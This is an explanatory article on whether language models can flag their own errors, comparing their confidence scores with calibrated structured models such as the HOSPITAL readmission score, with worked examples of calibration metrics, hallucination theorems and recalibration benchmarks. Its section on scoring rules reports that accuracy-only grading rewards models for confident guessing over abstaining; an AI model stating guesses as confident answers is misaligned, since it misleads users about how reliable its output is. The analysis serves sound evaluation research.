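# Can generative AI models assess and flag their own errors, and how do structured models compare?

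## What it means for a model to flag its own errors

Many statistical and machine-learning models attach a confidence score to their output, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be right. If the scores are good, people can use most outputs without checking them and spend their time on the doubtful ones. Meteorologists have studied the quality of probability forecasts since at least 1950, and medicine and banking have long relied on models that output probabilities. Large language models, which write text in response to an instruction, are now used in some of the same fields. It would be useful to check only their doubtful outputs too, but it is much less clear whether their confidence scores are good enough for that.

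A structured model is fitted to labelled records with fixed fields and outputs a probability or number for a predefined outcome. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees are common examples. A generative model produces open-ended output, usually text. A structured model's output probability already expresses its confidence. A language model's confidence must be obtained separately, by asking the model for it, using the probabilities it gave to its own words, or asking it the same question several times.

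### A risk score and a summary

The simplified HOSPITAL score uses six fields in a patient's record to estimate the risk of readmission soon after discharge. Low haemoglobin, low sodium and an unplanned admission count one point each, active cancer and a stay of eight days or more count two each, and admissions in the previous year add as many as five. A lookup then converts the total into a risk. *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission* (Robinson and Hudali, 2017) uses a risk of 5% for 0 to 4 points, 10% for 5 or 6, and 20% for 7 or more.

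The generative counterpart is a language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a summary for the next doctor. Hospitals already use such tools, including Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and the chart summaries built into Epic's records software (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026, *OmitEHR*). In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise 30 Dutch discharge letters, altered from real ones to protect patients, and asked 31 clinicians to judge every summary on 33 points of content, such as whether the admission date was correct.

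### What counts as an error

The risk score's predictions can be checked against what happened to the patients. In *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization*, Mathys, Bütikofer and colleagues (2023) enrolled 934 patients from four Swiss hospitals. A study nurse phoned them 30 days after discharge, contacted relatives and family doctors if nobody answered, and then searched the hospital's records if needed. The team established outcomes for 924 patients, of whom 122 (13.2%) had an unplanned readmission or died.

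A stated risk of 20% is not wrong about an individual patient, whether or not that patient comes back. Errors in the everyday sense appear only once someone sets a cut-off. With the cut-off at 4 points, the simplified score's high-risk group included 57% of the patients who returned or died, but only 23% of the patients in that group returned or died. Anyone with the list of outcomes can then count the missed patients and false alarms and get the same totals.

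Summaries have no equivalent, so somebody has to check each one against the notes, and the text can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The clinicians recruited by Deschepper and colleagues accepted 78% of the content items. Their most common complaint was missing information (15.6% of all content answers), well ahead of irrelevant detail (4.8%) and hallucination (3.1%), meaning content with no basis in the source. They also disagreed a good deal. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, had a median of 0.36 across pairs of clinicians. Part of that is an artefact, since kappa drops when nearly every answer is "yes", as it was for questions about layout. On content alone, though, a related statistic for the whole group was only 0.22. Consensus was weakest on medication. In one letter, vitamin D was listed among the drugs on admission but not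 on the discharge list. GPT-4o marked it as unchanged, and some raters called this a hallucination.

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how the judge defines a hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at the company Augnito ran two automated judges over the same notes from 100 consultations. The rate was 35% with a judge instructed to reject anything not stated outright in the transcript. It fell to 9%, close to the human annotators' 10%, with a judge that allowed reasonable clinical inference and could consult a medical knowledge base.

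Human raters can also be literal. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters labelled a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy (brain dysfunction caused by liver disease) as a hallucination. The model had inferred it from confusion and a history of cirrhosis, both mentioned in the call, and nobody reported the inference as inaccurate. Some summaries in the study recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only mentioned considering it. An error count that treats these two cases alike is of limited use to the receiving team.

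Omissions are even harder to flag. A checker can go through a summary's claims one at a time, but as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed list of missing facts to check. They built an omission detector and showed two board-certified clinicians its 250 top-ranked candidates from 25 summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141 as clinically meaningful, and both accepted only 71. A summary can also mislead even when nearly every sentence is accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of leaving out a pending investigation, which makes an open question look settled.

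The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or whole summaries. In *CARE*, a system for marking doubtful content in medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that 6.1% of summary sentences in one collection of hospital stays were unsupported. Those summaries were about 17 sentences long, so if errors fell independently, about 66% of summaries would contain at least one. Asking reviewers whether they trust a summary as a whole gives a third measure. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both clinician reviewers trusted 85.3% of 292 AI-written summaries from a Dutch hospital, compared with 95.5% of the physician-written ones.

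### Flagging an output and raising an alarm

People use "flagging errors" to mean two things. The first applies to a single output, which goes to a person for review if its confidence score falls below a preset threshold. The second applies to a whole system, where someone measures the error rate over many outputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds a tolerated level.

The CARE system flags single outputs. A language model grades each summary sentence five times for support in the source notes, the average becomes the sentence's score, and a score at or below the threshold earns a red mark. Nobody needs to know at that moment whether the sentence is true. (The model that grades is not the model that wrote the summary, so strictly speaking Bedi and colleagues have one model flagging another's errors. For a model to flag its own, the score has to come from the model that produced the text.)

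Raising an alarm about either a structured or a generative model requires labelled outcomes. Labels for the readmission score take 30 days to arrive, and summaries have to be labelled by people who have time to read them. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes how clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London assess AI-written summaries, and notes that there is little guidance on monitoring these systems for drift after deployment. A second language model can do some of the grading, but it also needs monitoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic re-validation for the grader.

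A hospital can monitor average confidence instead of collecting labels only while confidence still matches accuracy, and the alarm is meant partly to detect when that match breaks down. A model that outputs 0.90 for everything will still output 0.90 after its accuracy drops to 70%. The hospital also needs a fairly large number of labels, because ten errors in 100 graded summaries are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

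### Calibration, ranking and the threshold

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Model B gives its 90 right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its 10 wrong ones 0.80.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Of the outputs with a confidence of 0.80, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

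$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Model A's predictions all fall in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE is 0. For Model B, the sum is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089. The result depends on where the bins lie. If one bin covered everything from 0.8 to 1, Model B's ECE would be 0.071. This sensitivity is one reason *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) does not rank methods by ECE.

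Ranking ability is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. This measure is called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a predictor such as the HOSPITAL score, the comparison is between a patient who had the outcome and one who did not. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its answers tie, and Model B has an AUROC of 1.

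The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A gets (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09, and Model B gets (90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.064. Berta and colleagues split the score into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that remains because the stated probabilities fail to tell cases apart. Model B's score is all calibration error, and a function fitted on labelled cases could remove that error by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.80 to 0. No such function could remove Model A's error, which is all refinement error, because Model A gives every answer the same probability.

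Coverage and the residual error rate also describe what a threshold achieves. Coverage is the share of outputs that pass the threshold and are used without review, and the residual error rate is the share of those outputs that are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.089 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.064 |
| Answers flagged (confidence below 0.90) | 0 | 10 |
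| Coverage | 100% | 90% |
| Residual error rate | 10% | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.91 would flag all of Model A's answers, and no threshold would flag only some of them. So the better-calibrated model is useless for flagging errors. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error but carries no information about any single answer. They add that calibration depends on both the model and the set of cases. If Model A got 49 of 50 diagnosis questions and 41 of 50 dosage questions right, it would be perfectly calibrated across all 100 questions but off by eight percentage points on each half.

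Model B has a different weakness. A threshold of 0.90 catches all its errors, but finding that threshold required knowing which answers were wrong. A user who took the scores at face value and accepted any answer rated at least 75% likely to be right would flag nothing and miss all ten errors. Flagging therefore requires ranking, and choosing the threshold in advance also requires calibration or, failing that, a set of labelled cases on which to find the threshold. Bedi and colleagues used labelled cases to set theirs.

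Something close to Model A occurs in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence looks much the same for right and wrong answers. The readmission score is similar, with reasonable calibration but an AUROC of only 0.66. When an outcome is rare, even a constant forecast can get a low Brier score. Forecasting 13.2% for every patient would have scored about 0.115, close to the readmission score's 0.11, which Mathys and colleagues read as very good accuracy.

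Most real scores fall between A and B, and using them to filter out errors can mean discarding many right answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate among the remaining answers to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, which left about 38 of every 100 answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, about 28% of the right answers still had to be discarded.

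Evidence on how close real models come to Model B includes mathematical results, benchmarks, tests of both kinds of model on the same records, and laboratory experiments on language models. Deployed systems also provide evidence on what thresholds, feedback and governance measures achieve.

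## What theory says about confidence and correctness

### How a structured model learns a probability

Developers train a structured model by having it output a probability for each labelled case and adjusting it to reduce a loss, which measures how far its probabilities were from what happened. The usual loss is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss on a case is 0.11 if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

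Suppose that 20% of the patients with a particular record return to hospital. If a model outputs a readmission probability *p* for all of them, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at *p* = 0.2, where the average loss is 0.500. The loss is 0.545 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.693 at *p* = 0.5. The same calculation works for any other frequency. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The plain gap between forecast and outcome is not proper, because for the same patients it averages 0.32 at a forecast of 0.2 and 0.20 at a forecast of 0. Training on it would teach the model to rule out readmission for the whole group.

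A model that fully minimises log loss therefore outputs the true frequency of each outcome given its inputs. If a hospital predicts whichever outcome is more likely, the chance of error is one minus that outcome's probability, or 20% for these patients.

A model needs enough data to learn accurate probabilities. If ten patients share a record and their true risk is 20%, there is an 11% chance that none of them returns, in which case a flexible model fitted to those ten would learn a risk near zero. Training on the same data many times makes the problem worse. Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier and tracked the calibration error and refinement error in its loss on held-out images. The two errors were lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss left each above its minimum. The researchers propose stopping when refinement error is lowest and recalibrating afterwards.

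The model must also be flexible enough to represent the right frequencies. Logistic regression adds up separate effects. If two conditions are far more dangerous together than that sum implies, the model will understate the risk for patients who have both, however much data it is trained on.

Reweighting breaks the link on purpose. When an outcome is rare, developers sometimes count each case of it several times so that the model does not neglect it. With a weight of *w* on the rare outcome, the loss is lowest at

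$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

where *q* is the true frequency. In the Swiss readmission study, where 13.2% of patients returned or died, balancing the two groups would take a weight of about 6.6. A patient with a true risk of 5% would then get an output of 26%, and a patient with a true risk of 20% would get 62%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but nobody should read the outputs as probabilities until someone has undone the weighting.

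Finally, new cases have to resemble the ones the model learned from. A model that learned the right frequencies at one hospital may not have the right ones for another, where similar records carry a different risk.

### From the next word to the answer

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses the same loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated without correction.

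When a language model is calibrated, its probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding words in the training data. The training loss does not depend on whether the resulting sentence is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated on the next word, yet they write mostly gibberish.

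The probability of a particular string of words is also hard to convert into the probability of an answer, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives 0.15 to each of four ways of writing the right answer and 0.25 to the only natural way of writing a wrong one. The right answer has a total probability of 0.60, but the most likely single string is wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones. In practice, people sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing.

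Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which distorts token confidence further. If *r* is the reasoning text, the probability of answer *a* to question *q* is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Token confidence usually captures only the last factor, for the one reasoning text that the model wrote. Suppose six in ten reasoning texts conclude that a dose is 40 mg and the other four conclude that it is 400 mg. In every run, the model will give a probability of about 0.99 to the dose it has just derived, although it arrives at 40 mg only 60% of the time. Even the 60% only measures how often the model reaches that answer, and the right dose could be 400 mg.

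After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on human preferences or on a reward for correct answers, which changes its probabilities again. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60% likely to be right and answer B 40% likely. Log loss is lowest when the model outputs A 60% of the time. If a right answer instead earns one point, a model that outputs A with probability *s* averages 0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) points, which is highest at *s* = 1. Unless the reward also scores the model's confidence, as it does in some newer methods, reward training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still wrong 40% of the time. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse calibrated afterwards.

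### Why calibrated base models state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model, which has had only pretraining, must produce some false statements if it is calibrated, even if its training data contain none. Their proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone ate for lunch on a given day and where. It assumes that the training documents are independent samples with at most one such fact each, that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that every statement missing from the training data is about equally likely to be true.

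The argument uses an old estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If half of the lunch posts in the training data describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of future posts will describe lunches that the training data lack. A model calibrated to such posts has to give unseen lunches about half of its probability. It cannot tell which unseen lunches took place, and nearly all the possible ones did not, so about half of the lunches it describes will be false. With at least 99% probability over the training data,

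$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,\lvert\text{facts}\rvert}{\lvert\text{falsehoods}\rvert} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents.

In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same frequency, on average. This measures how often the model produces a statement, whereas a confidence score estimates how likely the statement is to be true. A model could therefore be calibrated in this sense, produce falsehoods at the predicted rate and still give each of them a low confidence score. Kalai and Vempala regard their result as consistent with work that detects hallucinations from a model's internal state or by asking it further questions.

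This framework also gives "fact" a technical meaning, which is anything that the source of the documents could produce (*Innovation*, 2026). A model trained on text from Wikipedia counts as hallucinating when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### Generating an answer and judging one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tied errors in generation to errors in judging whether an output is valid. They take a set of plausible outputs, some valid (*V*) and the rest erroneous (*E*), and build a test that is half valid outputs from the training distribution and half errors picked uniformly at random. The language model serves as the judge. An output counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. For any base model and error-free training data,

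$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the cut-off with the total probability that the training distribution gives to them.

The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the test. A valid output that the judge rejects has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| under the model, so all such outputs together have a probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. If calibration requires the model to put more than |*V*|/|*E*| of its probability below the cut-off, the excess must fall on errors. When the last two terms are small, a model that misjudges 10%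 of the test will get at least about 20% of its outputs wrong.

Log loss is also the reason to expect a small δ. If the model gave the outputs above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a constant and renormalising would lower the loss. Training that has reached a minimum has already made this simple correction.

In the theorem, judging has a lower error rate than generating, but the errors in the judging test are random. A model's own errors are mostly ones to which it gave a fairly high probability. A judge that rejects nearly every random falsehood can still accept the falsehoods that the model tends to write, so the theorem does not show that models can catch their own mistakes.

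Kalai and colleagues use this inequality to strengthen the earlier result and extend it to questions and to training data in which "I don't know" is sometimes the answer. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the third term of Kalai and Vempala's bound is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless unless more than 82% of the birthdays appear once. In the newer theorem the corresponding term is only 2/364. A perfectly calibrated base model trained on 100 million examples, 20% of them birthdays that appear once, would err at least 18% of the time. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

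Neither theorem makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It escapes the bound because it is a very poor model of ordinary text. The theorems also leave many real errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references, since publications usually appear in many places, yet invented references were among the best-known early hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models invent them because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

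### A scoring rule for guesses

Most tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know". They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, and abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way.

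Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *p* exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

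| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at *p* = 0.6 | at *p* = 0.8 | at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2026 paper shows that the grading method can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When told that there was no penalty and that it should guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was slightly ahead on accuracy too, with 21.8% against o4-mini's 20.2%.

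Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the scoring rules were included in the questions, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

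This shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing such scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models towards different tests. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, went further, saying that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

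Stating the penalty also did not make the models good at judging when to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Under the instructions, answering at a penalty of 3 was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

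Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also note that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. They used a rescaled version of the rule as the reward in training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and found no consistent gains. Training a separate copy of the model to judge the answers worked better on one set of trivia questions, where the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, which the judge had not trained on, the system still scored worse than it would have by never answering.

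### When to pass a case to a person

In these tests an abstention simply scores zero. In a hospital or a bank it usually means that someone has to review the case, and the best threshold depends on what the review costs. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of this trade-off in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. If a wrong output costs *C*ₑ and a review costs *C*ᵣ, then using an output that has a probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*)*C*ₑ on average. Review is cheaper when

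$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Suppose an error that slips through takes 40 minutes to fix. If a review takes two minutes, every output with a confidence below 0.95 should go to a reviewer. If a review takes ten minutes, the threshold drops to 0.75. The confidence-target rule is the same rule, with points instead of minutes. With a penalty of 3, abstaining gives up the one point a right answer would earn, and a wrong answer scores four points less than a right one, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

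Chow's rule in this simple form assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that *p* is the true probability. For a structured model that meets the conditions above, the top probability can serve as *p*. More generally, if a score is calibrated, a share *p* of the outputs that score *p* are right, so no other rule based on that score alone has a lower expected cost. Even then, the rule may save nothing. Model A in the previous section gave every answer a confidence of 0.90, so the rule would send all its answers to review if an error cost more than ten reviews, and none if it cost less. For scores that are not calibrated, some methods use labelled cases to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors, even with a modest number of cases.

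### Are these failures all miscalibration?

Hu and colleagues argue that many language model failures that researchers usually study separately are forms of miscalibration. They distinguish four kinds. An example of probabilistic miscalibration is a model that keeps choosing 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Semantic miscalibration is confidence that does not match correctness. Distributional miscalibration is producing a narrow range of outputs when many would be valid, such as stories that repeat the same clichés. In metacognitive miscalibration, a model misjudges its own competence and, for example, uses a thousand tokens to work out 2 + 3. In each case, they compare the model's distribution with the one it should match.

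Hu and colleagues call the framework "diagnostic rather than causal", but later write that progress requires "targeting this root", meaning the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. The causal claim is more interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. They point out that retrieving documents reduces hallucination and sampling more randomly increases variety, but neither fixes the other problems. They take this as a sign that such remedies only patch a deeper fault, though the same results would be expected if the problems were separate. Better evidence would be a change in training that improved a model's confidence scores and also, without being designed to, made its stories more varied and its use of tools more sensible. They do cite research in which successive stages of post-training reduced variety, and the GPT-4 plots show a loss of calibration after reinforcement learning.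 The losses of variety and calibration may therefore share a cause in post-training, but this does not show that a single fault causes all four problems.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still hallucinate every time, as Kalai and colleagues show with a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. If the model were always right but still stated 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration error. One of Hu and colleagues' own examples, a model saying that "strawberry" contains two Rs, has a similar problem. The miscount comes at least partly from processing text as tokens instead of letters, and better calibration would only lower the model's confidence in its wrong count.

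A base model that reproduces the distribution of its training text comes close to what Hu and colleagues want for stories and opinions. But according to the theorem on arbitrary facts, reproducing that distribution also forces the model to state falsehoods about such facts. The right target for the output therefore depends on the task, and their framework leaves that choice to the user. The framework is a reasonable checklist for evaluating a model, but only the match between confidence and correctness is directly relevant to flagging errors.

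### The size of the effects

None of these theorems gives an error rate for a particular model. Calculating the floor on hallucination requires counting how many facts of a given kind appear once in the training data and measuring the model's miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring miscalibration at the level of facts may be intractable, because each fact has so many wordings. The floor also falls one for one as miscalibration rises. In the birthday example, a miscalibration (δ) of 0.18 would remove the floor, and post-training can easily change δ. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

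Structured models have the same gap between theory and practice. Log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, but we can't infer from this how close a readmission model fitted to a few thousand patients comes to that minimum. To find out, we have to compare its probabilities with what happened to the patients.

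## How well the probabilities of structured models match outcomes

It is risky to take a structured model's probabilities at face value, as many people do, even though training rewards the model for matching observed frequencies. As Berta and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, work around 2000 showed that boosted trees, small neural networks and support vector machines (which score a case by its distance from a dividing boundary) usually needed correction. In 2017 another group found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. More recent evidence shows that well-tuned structured models usually need little correction on cases like those they learned from, but the probabilities from models fitted to a few hundred people can be far off.

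### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a function that converts its output probabilities into corrected ones. Developers fit this function on labelled cases that were not in the model's training data. Suppose a readmission model is run on 300 patients who were not in its training data and whose outcomes are known, and it assigns each of three risks to 100 of them.

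| Stated risk | Patients who returned | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 100 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25 of 100 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

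$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The developer picks the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. Here they are 0.5 and −1.10, which means taking the square root of the odds and then dividing by three. A stated risk of 90% has odds of 9. The square root is 3, and dividing by three gives odds of 1, which is a risk of 50%.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature *T*. It sets *a* to 1/*T* and leaves out *b*. The best *T* here is about 2.6, which pulls every risk towards 50%. Because a stated 50% always stays at 50%, the method cannot correct a model whose risks are too high overall, and in this example it makes the lowest risk estimate worse. It is better suited to tasks with many possible classes, where it divides the log-probability of every class by *T* and converts the results back to probabilities that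 add up to 1. This doesn't change which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated risk should never get a lower corrected risk. It sorts the cases by stated risk and gives each group its observed frequency. If the frequency falls from one group to the next, it merges the two. For example, if 40 of 100 patients with a stated risk of 60% returned, but only 30 of 100 with a stated risk of 70% did, both groups would get a corrected risk of 35%.

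On these 300 patients, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.22 with temperature scaling and to 0.18 with either of the other methods. A fair test would use new patients, because a flexible function can fit chance patterns in a small sample. If none of the 20 patients with the lowest score returned, isotonic regression would give later patients with that score a risk of zero, and if even one of them returned, the log loss would be infinite. A variant, Venn–Abers, runs isotonic regression twice for each new patient, once assuming the patient will return and once assuming the patient won't, then combines the two results. In this case it would give a risk of 1/22, or 4.5%.

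### What CalArena found

*CalArena* is the largest test of recalibration so far. Berta and colleagues collected 1,791 experiments, each consisting of one model's predictions on one dataset. Of these, 832 come from eight classical models, such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, on 104 tabular datasets with two possible outcomes. Others come from newer tabular models, most of them foundation models trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. A tabular foundation model reads a new dataset's labelled records as context and predicts the remaining cases without further training. The benchmark also includes image classifiers.

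The researchers fitted each recalibration method on one set of predictions and measured the fall in Brier score on another. Since recalibration can't reduce refinement error, any fall in the score must come from lower calibration error. A recalibration function that blurs the differences between cases adds refinement error, which raises the score. For each family of models, the table gives the largest average fall in Brier score among the 19 methods, with 95% intervals.

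| Models and task | Experiments | Largest average gain in Brier score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two outcomes | 832 | 0.0036 ± 0.0039 | Quadratic scaling |
| Newer tabular, two outcomes | 314 | 0.0025 ± 0.0047 | Quadratic scaling |
| Vision, two outcomes | 13 | 0.0348 ± 0.0165 | Venn–Abers |
| Classical tabular, several outcomes | 520 | 0.0065 ± 0.0064 | Boosted trees (CatBoost) |
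| Newer tabular, several outcomes | 84 | 0.0003 ± 0.0005 | Spline |
| Vision, several outcomes | 20 | 0.0517 ± 0.0182 | Structured matrix scaling |
| Vision, 1,000 outcomes | 8 | 0.0042 ± 0.0024 | Ensemble temperature scaling |

If every stated probability were off by six percentage points, correcting them all would improve the Brier score by 0.06², or 0.0036. A gain of 0.0348 corresponds to errors of about 19 points. By this measure, the tabular models with two outcomes were fairly well calibrated before recalibration, even though their developers had tuned them for AUROC, which does not measure calibration. The vision networks were not well calibrated. Picking the best of 19 methods after the fact also makes recalibration look slightly more effective than it is.

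On the classical models with two outcomes, the uncorrected model beat about half of the recalibration methods in a typical experiment, and the best method beat only about 60% of its competitors. Given these close results and the small average gain, recalibration probably helped a few models a lot and most hardly at all. Berta and colleagues do not report the gains for each model.

Smooth functions did best. For two outcomes, the top methods across the three benchmarks were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. All three are variations on the formula above (quadratic scaling adds a squared term). The version of Platt scaling in the popular scikit-learn software, which is applied to the probability itself, did much worse on tabular data. One likely reason is that the log-odds version can leave good probabilities unchanged (with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0), but the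 scikit-learn version can't.

When there were several possible outcomes, or classes, the most consistent method was structured matrix scaling, from *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025). It lets the correction for one class depend on the probabilities of the others. With ten classes it has 110 numbers to fit, so it penalises large values, with a strength that depends on the number of labelled cases and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling fits the same 110 numbers without the penalties, and it worsened the vision networks' average Brier score by 0.10.

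Methods that sort predictions into bins and replace each prediction with its bin's observed frequency mostly did badly. General-purpose boosted trees used as recalibrators also mostly did badly, although CatBoost was competitive on two of the benchmarks. Restricting CatBoost to shallow trees and forcing it to preserve the order of the predictions improved its results.

### Why a good calibration error can mislead

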